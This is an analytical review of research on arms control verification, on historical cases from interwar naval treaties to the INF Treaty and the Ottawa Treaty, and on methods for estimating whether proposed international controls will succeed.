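
### Agreements that need no inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. One could secretly try to arm. The other can respond by building its own weapons, imposing sanctions or attacking, all of which involve losses. Under a deal, the first state does not arm, and in return the second makes concessions, which it withdraws if it catches the first cheating.

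In a "closed" deal, the second state relies entirely on its own intelligence. Such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where:

- δ is the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now, between 0 and 1
- λ is the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period
- τ is the probability that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S is the total value that the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict
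- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period
- G is the cheater's gain from arming, compared with what it would get if the other state caught and punished it.

The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses its reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails but the other state detects it. The right side is what the cheater expects to gain, minus the cost of trying.

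Suppose δ = 0.95, S = 4, k = 0.1 and G = 11. In the model, the disputed issues are worth 1 per period, or 20 in total at this δ, so the deal saves a fifth of their value. If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each period, the condition becomes 0.38 + 3.42τ ≥ 0.945, so the chance of detection must be at least about 17 percent per period. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the condition becomes 1.14 + 2.66τ ≥ 3.035, and the chance of detection must be at least about 71 percent. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

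In this example, if the chance of success were above about 37 percent, even certain detection would not be enough. Coe and Vaynman rule out such cases by assuming that periods are short, so a state can always react before its rival has armed very far. Their results are therefore less reliable for weapons that a state could finish before anyone could respond.

The formula also explains why some limits are easier to check than others. A country with advanced nuclear technology needs closer watching, because it could build a bomb quickly. Holding that country to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, since a few hidden bombs would matter less. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons because they are large and look different from civilian ships.

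### Agreements that need inspectors

If intelligence alone is not good enough, the state that might arm can agree to inspections, in what Coe and Vaynman call an "open" deal. In their model, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming. But inspectors may also learn where to aim missiles, how well the army is equipped or whom to recruit for a coup.

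An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition. Its total value must be at least what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its new knowledge plus what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. Otherwise, no division of the benefits will keep both sides in the deal.

To extend the example, suppose conflict would be worth 13 to the inspecting state and 3 to the other state, or 14 to the other state if it had already armed. If arming has a 10 percent chance of success per period, a deal can survive inspections that raise the value of conflict to the inspecting state from 13 to as much as 16. If the chance is 30 percent, the limit is about 13.8. Faster arming thus requires more intrusive inspections but reduces how much they can safely reveal.

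The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Plants that make fissile material are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb takes little space and could happen on many military bases, so a ban on that step alone would need far more intrusive checks. The trade-off also depends on the country. Inspections pose little risk to a state with a free press and civilian-owned plants, but much more to one whose army runs the plants and keeps the government in power.

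Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the problem. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. Better sensors could make inspectors unnecessary. Open societies should find it easier to reach agreements with each other, because outsiders can already see much of what they do.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

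After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and accept inspections. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because it believed the programmes had continued.

American intelligence could not settle the question alone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed them. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it could have helped his enemies kill him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed this danger, and almost all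 the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or other sites connected with his protection.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the United States invaded in March 2003 even though UN inspectors had returned the previous November, visited presidential sites and found no stockpiles.

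### Warships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the large warships of the main naval powers without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's naval leaders were confident they would hear about one from spies or newspapers. Small violations were harder to detect, as the oversized Japanese and Italian cruisers showed, but officials thought such violations would matter little.

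Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, notably at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, but never agreed on any. Countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly from trained reserves, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought it had been effective supervision.

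Britain opposed inspections of its own forces because they would have revealed how weak those forces were. The head of its navy ministry worried about exposing "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this weakness, it might have stopped believing Britain's 1925 promise to defend it against a German attack. US officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

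This is probably the best of the four tests, because the same governments in the same period limited the weapons they could monitor from outside and failed to limit the others. But governments at Geneva disagreed about more than inspections. Germany demanded equal rights to arm, France would not agree without security guarantees, and Hitler withdrew Germany from the conference in October 1933.

### The missile freeze and SALT I

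In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials also worried that inspectors might learn how American warheads worked. The talks failed, but eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which they checked with satellites. They could use satellites to count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

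Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) also points to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and for nuclear missiles. American satellites had found the main sites by 1962, but analysts could not easily tell which rockets were military. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known space centres.

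Other conditions had changed too. The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* acknowledges that the Soviet Union also refused a freeze in 1964 because it would have been left far behind in missile numbers. By 1972 it had caught up. SALT I was also a shallow agreement, which made it easier to accept. Better monitoring probably made the agreement possible, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it mattered.

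### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty of 1987, which remained in force until 2019, eliminated missiles that satellites could not reliably track because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night.

American officials proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which Soviet officials saw as a way to study their weapons. The Americans eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth and radar technology. During the internal debate, critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

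The hardest technical problem was distinguishing two missiles made at the same Soviet factory, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages looked the same. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the missile's container. It could identify an SS-20 without revealing the technical details of an SS-25.

Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, warned that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders decided that this would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering inspections inside missile factories, which went further than the American proposal to monitor the factory gates.

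The evidence from the second round is strong, but the evidence from the first is weaker. Much of the American alarm about inspections that Coe and Vaynman cite dates from 1987, after the first round had ended. In 1983 the two sides were also far apart on how many missiles each could keep and whether British and French missiles should count. Soviet negotiators walked out when new American missiles began arriving in Europe.

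Together, these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off arose in each setting, but not that it caused all of this spending or prevented an agreement on every weapon. They also judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials said during the talks, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can cite the risk of spying.

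### Which technologies are hardest to check?

Vaynman and Volpe explain the trade-off by two features of a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The second matters because inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about much else. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, counting some more than once because their features changed over time, for 29 cases in total.

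| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | Cases with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

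States reached some agreement in all 18 cases where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the 11 where they were not. How widely a technology was used made much less difference by itself, with agreements on 5 of the 8 narrow technologies and 17 of the 21 widespread ones, but it seems to have affected the kind of checks states accepted. In eight of the 16 cases in the second row, the agreements rely on national intelligence alone, and in several others they allow only limited inspections. The Korean armistice of 1953, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

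The contrast between 18 of 18 and 4 of 11 is probably exaggerated. A single treaty on conventional forces in Europe covers several of the technologies in the second row, and the victors of a war imposed the limits in three cases. Vaynman and Volpe also did the classification themselves, knowing which technologies had agreements. Another researcher might disagree about whether early satellites, for example, were easy to tell apart.

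Nuclear technology shows that states can overcome one of the two problems. The same plants can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, so outsiders need inspectors to tell which one a country is making. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections in 1967, they worried that their nuclear industry's secrets would be stolen, but not that inspections would expose their other military forces.

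Anti-satellite weapons had both problems. During the 1978–79 talks, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans refused and had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might create "an unacceptable risk" by revealing information about American space systems.

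Vaynman and Volpe note that these talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, even though the two countries were still able to sign SALT II in June 1979. Bennett's interviewees blamed the invasion for the talks' failure. It may have ended the talks, but it does not explain why the negotiators had made so little progress.

The only agreement in the last row of the table is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States blocked a protocol that would have added inspections, citing both problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong in this row too, and suggest that states may do better to restrict how they use such technologies than to limit who has them.

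### Do politics and military advantage matter more?

Coe and Vaynman argue that the domestic political disputes many earlier scholars saw as the main obstacle to arms control are largely about verification. Treaties need support from parliaments and generals, some of whom distrust any deal with a rival. If inspections carried no risk, a government could accept whatever checks its most suspicious critics wanted, and the critics would have little left to object to.

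Other scholars argue that governments use arms control to gain an advantage. The historian John Maurer, for example, found that the United States favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer a deal that preserves its lead to a more expensive arms race. They also considered whether governments between the world wars limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones, but found that the governments could not agree which weapons were offensive.

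Both replies are only partly convincing. Some opponents reject the limit itself, not just the checks. Some senators opposed the nuclear test ban because they wanted to keep the option of testing, and no inspection could have satisfied them. A deal that preserves one side's lead also requires the other side to stay behind permanently, and a rival that expects to catch up has good reason to refuse.

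The six abandoned proposals in the table of arms control cases suggest a more limited role for verification. It mattered in about half of these failures and was rarely the only problem. It was a major obstacle to the anti-satellite talks and the proposed ban on space weapons, and it contributed to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Other disputes were more important for the radiological weapons ban, the fissile material treaty and the nuclear freeze.

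### Political change as an opening

Vaynman's later work gives domestic politics a larger role. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, makes a state's intentions harder to predict. Other governments only need to become less certain that things will go on as before, even if they don't believe that a new leader wants peace.

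This can lead to an agreement in two ways:

- States that trusted each other's informal restraint become less sure of it, so they write the restraint down and add light monitoring, such as exchanges of information.
- Rivals that expected each other to cheat begin to think that cooperation might work, so they take a chance on an agreement with intensive monitoring.

A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a change of leadership lowers that estimate to 60 percent, the state still expects cheating, but a deal with strong inspections may now be worth trying.

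The INF Treaty is the main example of the second path. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, the month the second round of talks began. In September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and how much verification to demand topped their list of unresolved issues. The book's other cases include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

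Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), the dissertation behind the book, tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after adjusting for other influences. But leaders change often and arms control agreements are uncommon, so most leadership changes cannot have produced one. New leaders can also abandon their predecessors' agreements, as President Trump did when he left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

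## Which other features went with success?

International controls have succeeded most often when the states or companies that had to stop an activity lost little by stopping. Researchers have proposed many predictors besides this and verification, including public horror, a recent disaster, a small number of participants and a simple rule. Each fits some well-known cases but not others.

### A catalogue of attempted weapon limits

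*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, whether or not anyone signed a treaty. Its ratings fall into six groups.

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 24 | Blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica |
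| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons |
| Worked during the Cold War, then collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Short-lived | 3 | Limits on navies between the world wars |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 24 succeeded, or 59 percent (95 percent interval 43 to 72 percent). One of the 24, the series of limits on American and Russian nuclear forces, has since ended with New START.

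This success rate is probably too high. Five of the successes kept weapons out of places where few states wanted to put them, such as Antarctica, the Moon and the seabed. The catalogue also includes cases of restraint without an agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs in large numbers. Selection bias is a particular problem with these cases, because there is no record of the times when states could have shown such restraint but didn't.

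The same bias affects the finding that legal status matters little. In the catalogue, 20 of the 34 binding limits succeeded, compared with four of the six voluntary or tacit ones.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes by a limit's *desirability* and *feasibility*. Desirability depends on how horrible or destabilising the weapon seems, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, keep to it and check that others do, and on how many states must take part. They expect a limit to work best when both are high.

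### Low value and visible horror

Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet nine states keep them and almost none openly keeps chemical weapons, because chemical weapons have less military value. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and hardly affected the war's outcome. Bennett similarly concluded that, outside the nuclear field, states mostly agree to limit weapons that are largely obsolete compared with the alternatives.

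Horror at a weapon seems to matter most to a ban's success when the weapon adds little military advantage. States banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, because such fragments make wounds harder to treat without making an attack more effective. But armies have also mostly avoided expanding bullets since 1899, even though these stop people more reliably, which is why police forces use them.

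Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, proposed six traits that make weapons easier or harder to regulate.

| Trait | Expected effect | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Harder | Nuclear weapons | Landmines |
| Novelty | Unclear | – | – |
| Wide deployment | Harder to ban | Incendiary weapons | Landmines, cluster munitions |
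| Wounds that field hospitals can treat | Harder | Ordinary bullets | Possibly landmines |
| Disruption of the military or social order | Harder | Crossbows, submarines | Poison |
| Public notoriety | Easier | Landmines | Incendiary weapons |

Landmines are an exception to up to three of the traits, which Watts explains by the long campaign that made them notorious. Poison threatened rulers, but Watts argues that it disrupted politics more than warfare. These explanations are reasonable, but an account that explains its exceptions case by case is hard to prove wrong. Watts accepts that politics, culture and timing may matter more than anything about the weapon itself.

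Judging a weapon's value after the event creates a similar problem. In the 1990s the United States insisted that it needed landmines to defend South Korea. It would be circular to infer that mines had little military value because so many states gave them up, and then to use that low value to explain why states gave them up.

### Clear lines

A simple rule is easier to keep in wartime than a complicated one. Four cases illustrate why, though they also differ in other ways.

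**Poison gas.** In 1899 several governments agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that this did not break the rule. Britain and France soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, whatever the delivery method. All the major powers stockpiled gas in the Second World War, but apart from Japan's attacks on China, which could not retaliate in kind, they barely used it in battle. By then they knew that gas would bring retaliation and little advantage. "No gas" was also a limit that both sides could recognise without negotiating details.

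**The bombing of cities.** In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, but for almost a year Britain and Germany tried to limit their attacks on each other to military targets. These targets were often in or near cities, and bombs were too inaccurate to hit only them. On 24 August 1940, German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany began the Blitz, and both sides gave up restraint.

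**Submarines.** The law of naval warfare required an attacker to warn a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, which made giving a warning even more dangerous. Germany abandoned restraint in 1917. Governments reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936, but the rules collapsed again in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

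In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have deployed one since. The ban allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so armies could keep most of the military benefit.

Retaliation helped keep gas off the battlefield but made the bombing worse. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 in which one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. A rule that an army can break by accident is therefore fragile, because the other side may retaliate.

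Rules on how a weapon is used may be easier to agree than a ban, but harder to keep. Watts finds that states accept such rules more readily than a ban when the weapon is widely deployed. Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a ban might have worked better than rules on submarine use. The catalogue has four rules that allowed a weapon but restricted its use in war, covering submarines, landmines, incendiary weapons and the bombing of undefended cities. Three failed and one had mixed results.

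Complicated limits can work in peacetime, especially between two countries. The SALT and START agreements had long technical definitions, and both sides had years to settle disputes about them.

### Acting before deployment

Armies should find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet depend on. Blinding lasers fit this idea. According to Watts, the United States had at least ten laser systems in development in 1995, but they seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical equipment rather than to blind soldiers.

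Acting early also means guessing how a technology will develop. The 1899 conference banned three new weapons: gas projectiles, explosives dropped from balloons and expanding bullets. Only the ban on expanding bullets held. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban, like the laser ban, should describe a weapon's purpose instead of technical details that may change.

Many later successes involved technologies that were already in use. Companies were selling CFCs around the world when governments began to restrict them, and armies had laid tens of millions of landmines before the 1997 treaty. Controls can therefore succeed without early action, and the stalled proposals to ban weapons in space show that acting early does not guarantee success.

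### Few participants, substitutes and powerful sponsors

Agreement should be easier when few states need to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle most nuclear questions between themselves. Scharre and Lamberth blame the later collapse of several US-Soviet treaties partly on the rise of other powers. The INF Treaty, for example, did not limit China's missiles. But even two parties can fail to agree, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on anti-satellite weapons and arms sales.

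Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the best number of parties depends on the problem. Talks with one rival make sense when that rival's weapons are the main concern. A wide treaty suits a danger that could come from anywhere, provided that most states can comply without much burden.

Substitutes make it easier to give something up. They helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, as dazzlers helped the ban on blinding lasers. In 1963 the nuclear powers could stop testing in the atmosphere because they could continue underground. But a good substitute may leave much of the original danger in place, as underground testing did.

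Bennett found that sponsorship by a large state was very important in most cases. But it was not enough for the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed, or for the forest convention, which all the G7 countries supported. In both cases, states that would have borne much of the burden opposed the proposal. Support from such states is probably a better predictor of success than the sponsor's power, though it is harder to observe before talks begin.

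### Shocks and preparation

Bennett's interviews and case studies suggest that most treaties first need years, sometimes decades, of work by officials and experts on definitions and ways to check compliance. Then a political opening must allow governments to use that work. The opening usually requires a sense of urgency, from either a horrific use of the weapon or an imminent threat.

Shocks have often produced fast results. The Australia Group, for example, formed soon after Iraq used chemical weapons. But the bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement on atomic energy, nor did the birth of gene-edited children in 2018 lead to a moratorium. Shocks may do more to get a proposal onto the agenda than to settle the disputes that follow.

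Preparation is not sufficient either. Experts spent years working on ways to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the verification protocol still failed. Bennett's sample of enacted treaties also leaves out well-prepared proposals that never found an opening, and an opening is easier to recognise after a treaty has been enacted.

An opening for agreement can come even when relations are tense. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached SALT I during a thaw but negotiated the INF Treaty in a tenser period. Governments that wait for relations to improve may miss a chance to agree. The INF example is not clear-cut, because relations had already begun to improve under Gorbachev by the time the two countries signed.

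### Consensus talks and coalitions of willing states

In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on especially harmful weapons, met in Vienna to discuss blinding lasers and landmines. The members, who decide by consensus, banned the lasers but could not agree on mines, which only 14 states wanted to ban completely. The following year they adopted stricter rules that still allowed armies to use mines. The consensus rule alone cannot explain the different outcomes, because the forum and procedure were the same for both weapons. One difference was that armies already relied on mines but had not deployed blinding lasers.

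Supporters of a mine ban then left the consensus talks. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in Ottawa by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities and activists, helped recruit them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

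Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of the bombs fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. Norway began separate talks in February 2007, and 94 states signed a ban in December 2008. Some states joined only after negotiators wrote exceptions into the definition. Australia, for instance, made sure it could keep an artillery shell carrying a few guided submunitions.

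| | Consensus talks: chemical weapons | Coalition: landmines | Coalition: cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a signed treaty | About 13 years | 14 months | 22 months |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | None joined |
| International inspectors | Yes | No | No |

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty fits the same pattern, since a coalition negotiated it in a few months without any nuclear-armed state. Coalitions agree on a strong text quickly because the states that would lose most from it do not take part.

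The Ottawa Treaty still achieved a great deal. Its members include many former users and producers of mines, and 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Global Rift adds that even the main states outside the treaty largely avoided using mines for years.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed that. Russia has used mines on a huge scale, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the Ottawa Treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, leaving 162 members. Ukraine has declared that it is suspending the treaty during the war, but Canada and the UN say the treaty does not permit this. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats that states will buy cluster munitions and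 that the weapons will spread.

These withdrawals are some of the best evidence that military value matters. The treaty's text had not changed, but five members came to believe they needed mines. In January 2025, before any of the withdrawals took effect, Bennett noted that the war was arguably restoring the value of both weapons. But value does not explain everything, since Norway also borders Russia and has remained in both treaties.

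Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria, so the withdrawals are not the main reason.

### The same features in four fields

The earlier tables on arms control, export controls, biotechnology and the environment contain 47 proposals that are old enough to code. States adopted 28, weakened 7 and abandoned 12. Each cell below gives a case that fits the expected pattern, then one that does not. A proposal that lacked the feature and failed also counts as fitting.

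| Feature expected to help | Arms control | Export controls | Biotechnology | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to lose | Moon Agreement / radiological weapons | Five-power arms talks / CoCom | European cloning protocol / gene-edited children | Forest convention / solar geoengineering |
| Visible harm | Chemical weapons / nuclear freeze | Australia Group / Zangger Committee | None / recombinant DNA pause | Mercury / forest convention |
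| Recent shock | Non-proliferation / Baruch Plan | Nuclear Suppliers Group / five-power arms talks | Flu research pause / gene-edited children | CFCs / HFCs |
| Few participants | Intermediate-range missiles / anti-satellite limits | Nuclear Suppliers Group / US–Soviet arms talks | Flu research pause / none | CFCs / high seas treaty |
| Substitutes | Partial test ban / radiological weapons | Not applicable | Asilomar rules / gene-edited children | HFCs / none |
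| Clear line | Intermediate-range missiles / nuclear freeze | None / Missile Technology Control Regime | Flu research pause / gene-edited children | Whaling / solar geoengineering |
| Powerful sponsor | Partial test ban / fissile material cut-off | CoCom / five-power arms talks | US gain-of-function pause / Oviedo Convention | CFCs / forest convention |
| Before deployment | Moon Agreement / space weapons | Not applicable | Sterile seeds / gene drives | Geoengineering decision / CFCs |

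The best-supported feature across the four fields is that states had little to lose. At least eight of the 12 abandoned proposals would have required a state whose consent mattered to give up something it clearly wanted, such as a bomb programme, arms sales or income from forests. Substitutes probably help because they reduce what states lose. A small number of participants also seems to help, though less reliably. A clear line matters more for keeping a rule in wartime than for reaching an agreement, since states adopted most export control regimes despite their long technical lists. The links between success and visible harm, shocks or powerful sponsors have prominent exceptions in every field.

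Even the better-supported patterns could be partly due to chance. Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 256 ways, far more than the 47 cases. Testing each feature separately in four fields would take 32 comparisons. If no feature had any effect, and each comparison had an independent 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false pattern would be 81 percent. Anyone who knows the outcomes can also adjust what counts as a "shock" or a "clear line" until the cases fit. A fairer test would have people rate each proposal from documents written before its outcome was known, but none of these studies did that.

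## How can this record be turned into a probability?

The record supports at least three methods of estimating the chance that a new proposal will succeed. Using a different set of past cases, or a different definition of success, usually changes the estimate more than using a different method.

### Adding up the four fields

The 47 coded proposals divide by field as follows.

| Field | Adopted | Weakened | Abandoned | Share adopted | Share with any agreement |
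|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 7 | 2 | 6 | 47% | 60% |
| Export controls | 6 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 78% |
| Biotechnology | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 80% |
| Environment | 8 | 3 | 2 | 62% | 85% |
| All | 28 | 7 | 12 | 60% | 74% |

The 95 percent interval for the overall adoption rate is 45 to 72 percent, which does not account for selection bias. If 47 failed proposals are missing from the tables, the true adoption rate is 28 of 94, or 30 percent. The lower rate in arms control may also be due to chance, since it is based on 15 cases.

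In the total, a seven-month pause among biologists also counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only four of the 47 proposals clearly pass the stricter test already applied to environmental treaties, which requires a binding agreement that is in force, has its main limit intact and includes the countries that matter most. Those four are the agreements on CFCs, HFCs, mercury and chemical weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the partial test ban are borderline, because some nuclear-armed states never joined them. So four to six of the 47 pass, or 9 to 13 percent. No proposal on export controls or biotechnology does.

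### A smoothed rate for small samples

All five of Nelson's negotiations on chemical and biological weapons succeeded, but that does not make success certain in the sixth. A common correction, known as Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance for the next case as

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives the right estimate if, before seeing any cases, we thought every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. Five successes out of five then give 6/7, or 86 percent. Nelson's 35 agreements from 43 negotiations give 36/45, or 80 percent, and the 3 of 8 recorded for sea and space give 4/10, or 40 percent.

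With very few cases, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. None of the ten coded calls to halt biotechnology research produced a binding worldwide rule, so the formula gives 1/12, or 8 percent. Counting only the cloning proposal, the one call that reached UN treaty talks, raises the estimate to 1/3, or 33 percent, even though states have never agreed to this kind of rule.

A more general version lets us start somewhere other than 50 percent:

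(successes + *mp*) / (cases + *m*)

Here *p* is the rate we expected beforehand and *m* is how many cases that expectation counts as. Laplace's rule uses *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 2. In the other three fields, about 14 percent of proposals pass the stricter test. Using that rate as *p* lowers the estimate based on the ten biotechnology calls to 2 percent. Neither version corrects for failed proposals that are missing from the record.

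### A chain of steps

A second method estimates each stage separately and multiplies the results. For a proposal that has not yet reached talks, an illustrative calculation is

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10

| Step, if all earlier steps have happened | Chance | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Talks open | 0.3 | A guess. It would be right if about 100 proposals never reached the kind of talks Nelson recorded |
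| Talks produce a text | 0.8 | Measured: 35 of 43 negotiations |
| The text enters into force with the main powers | 0.6 | A rounded guess, close to the 6 of 9 agreements in the arms control table that took effect with both Washington and Moscow as members |
| The agreement lasts ten years | 0.7 | Measured on very few cases: 4 of the 6 agreements on US and Soviet or Russian nuclear missiles, warheads and missile defences that took effect |

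The final probability depends most on the guess in the first row, the chance that talks open. Raising that chance from 10 to 60 percent raises the final probability from 3 to 20 percent. Varying the second step across Nelson's 95 percent interval, 67 to 90 percent, changes the final probability only from 8 to 11 percent. If talks have already opened, the first step no longer applies and the final probability rises to 34 percent.

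The probability given to each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Governments that have spent years negotiating a treaty are more likely to ratify it than governments picked at random, so an average for all governments would be too low. Dividing the path into many steps can also make the answer too low. Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each give only 35 percent overall. A chain of steps also describes only one route, and negotiators sometimes find another, as Australia did when it took the blocked test-ban text to the General Assembly.

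### A yearly rate for deadlines

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. If the chance in each year is *r*, the chance that it happens within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

We can estimate *r* by dividing the number of agreements by the total time that proposals were pending. The 15 arms control proposals were pending for about 187 years in total, each measured from its first formal version to an agreement, a collapse or the present. The total treats the nuclear freeze as dropped in 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. Nine agreements in 187 years is 4.8 percent a year, which implies a 14 percent chance of agreement within three years and 39 percent within ten.

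Proposals were more likely to succeed in their first few years, however. Five of the 15, or 33 percent, led to an agreement within about three years. After that, the rate fell to about 2.7 percent a year. A constant rate therefore understates the chances of a new proposal and overstates those of one that has gone decades without agreement. Part of the higher early rate may come from how the proposals are dated, since governments sometimes put forward a formal version only when a deal is already close.

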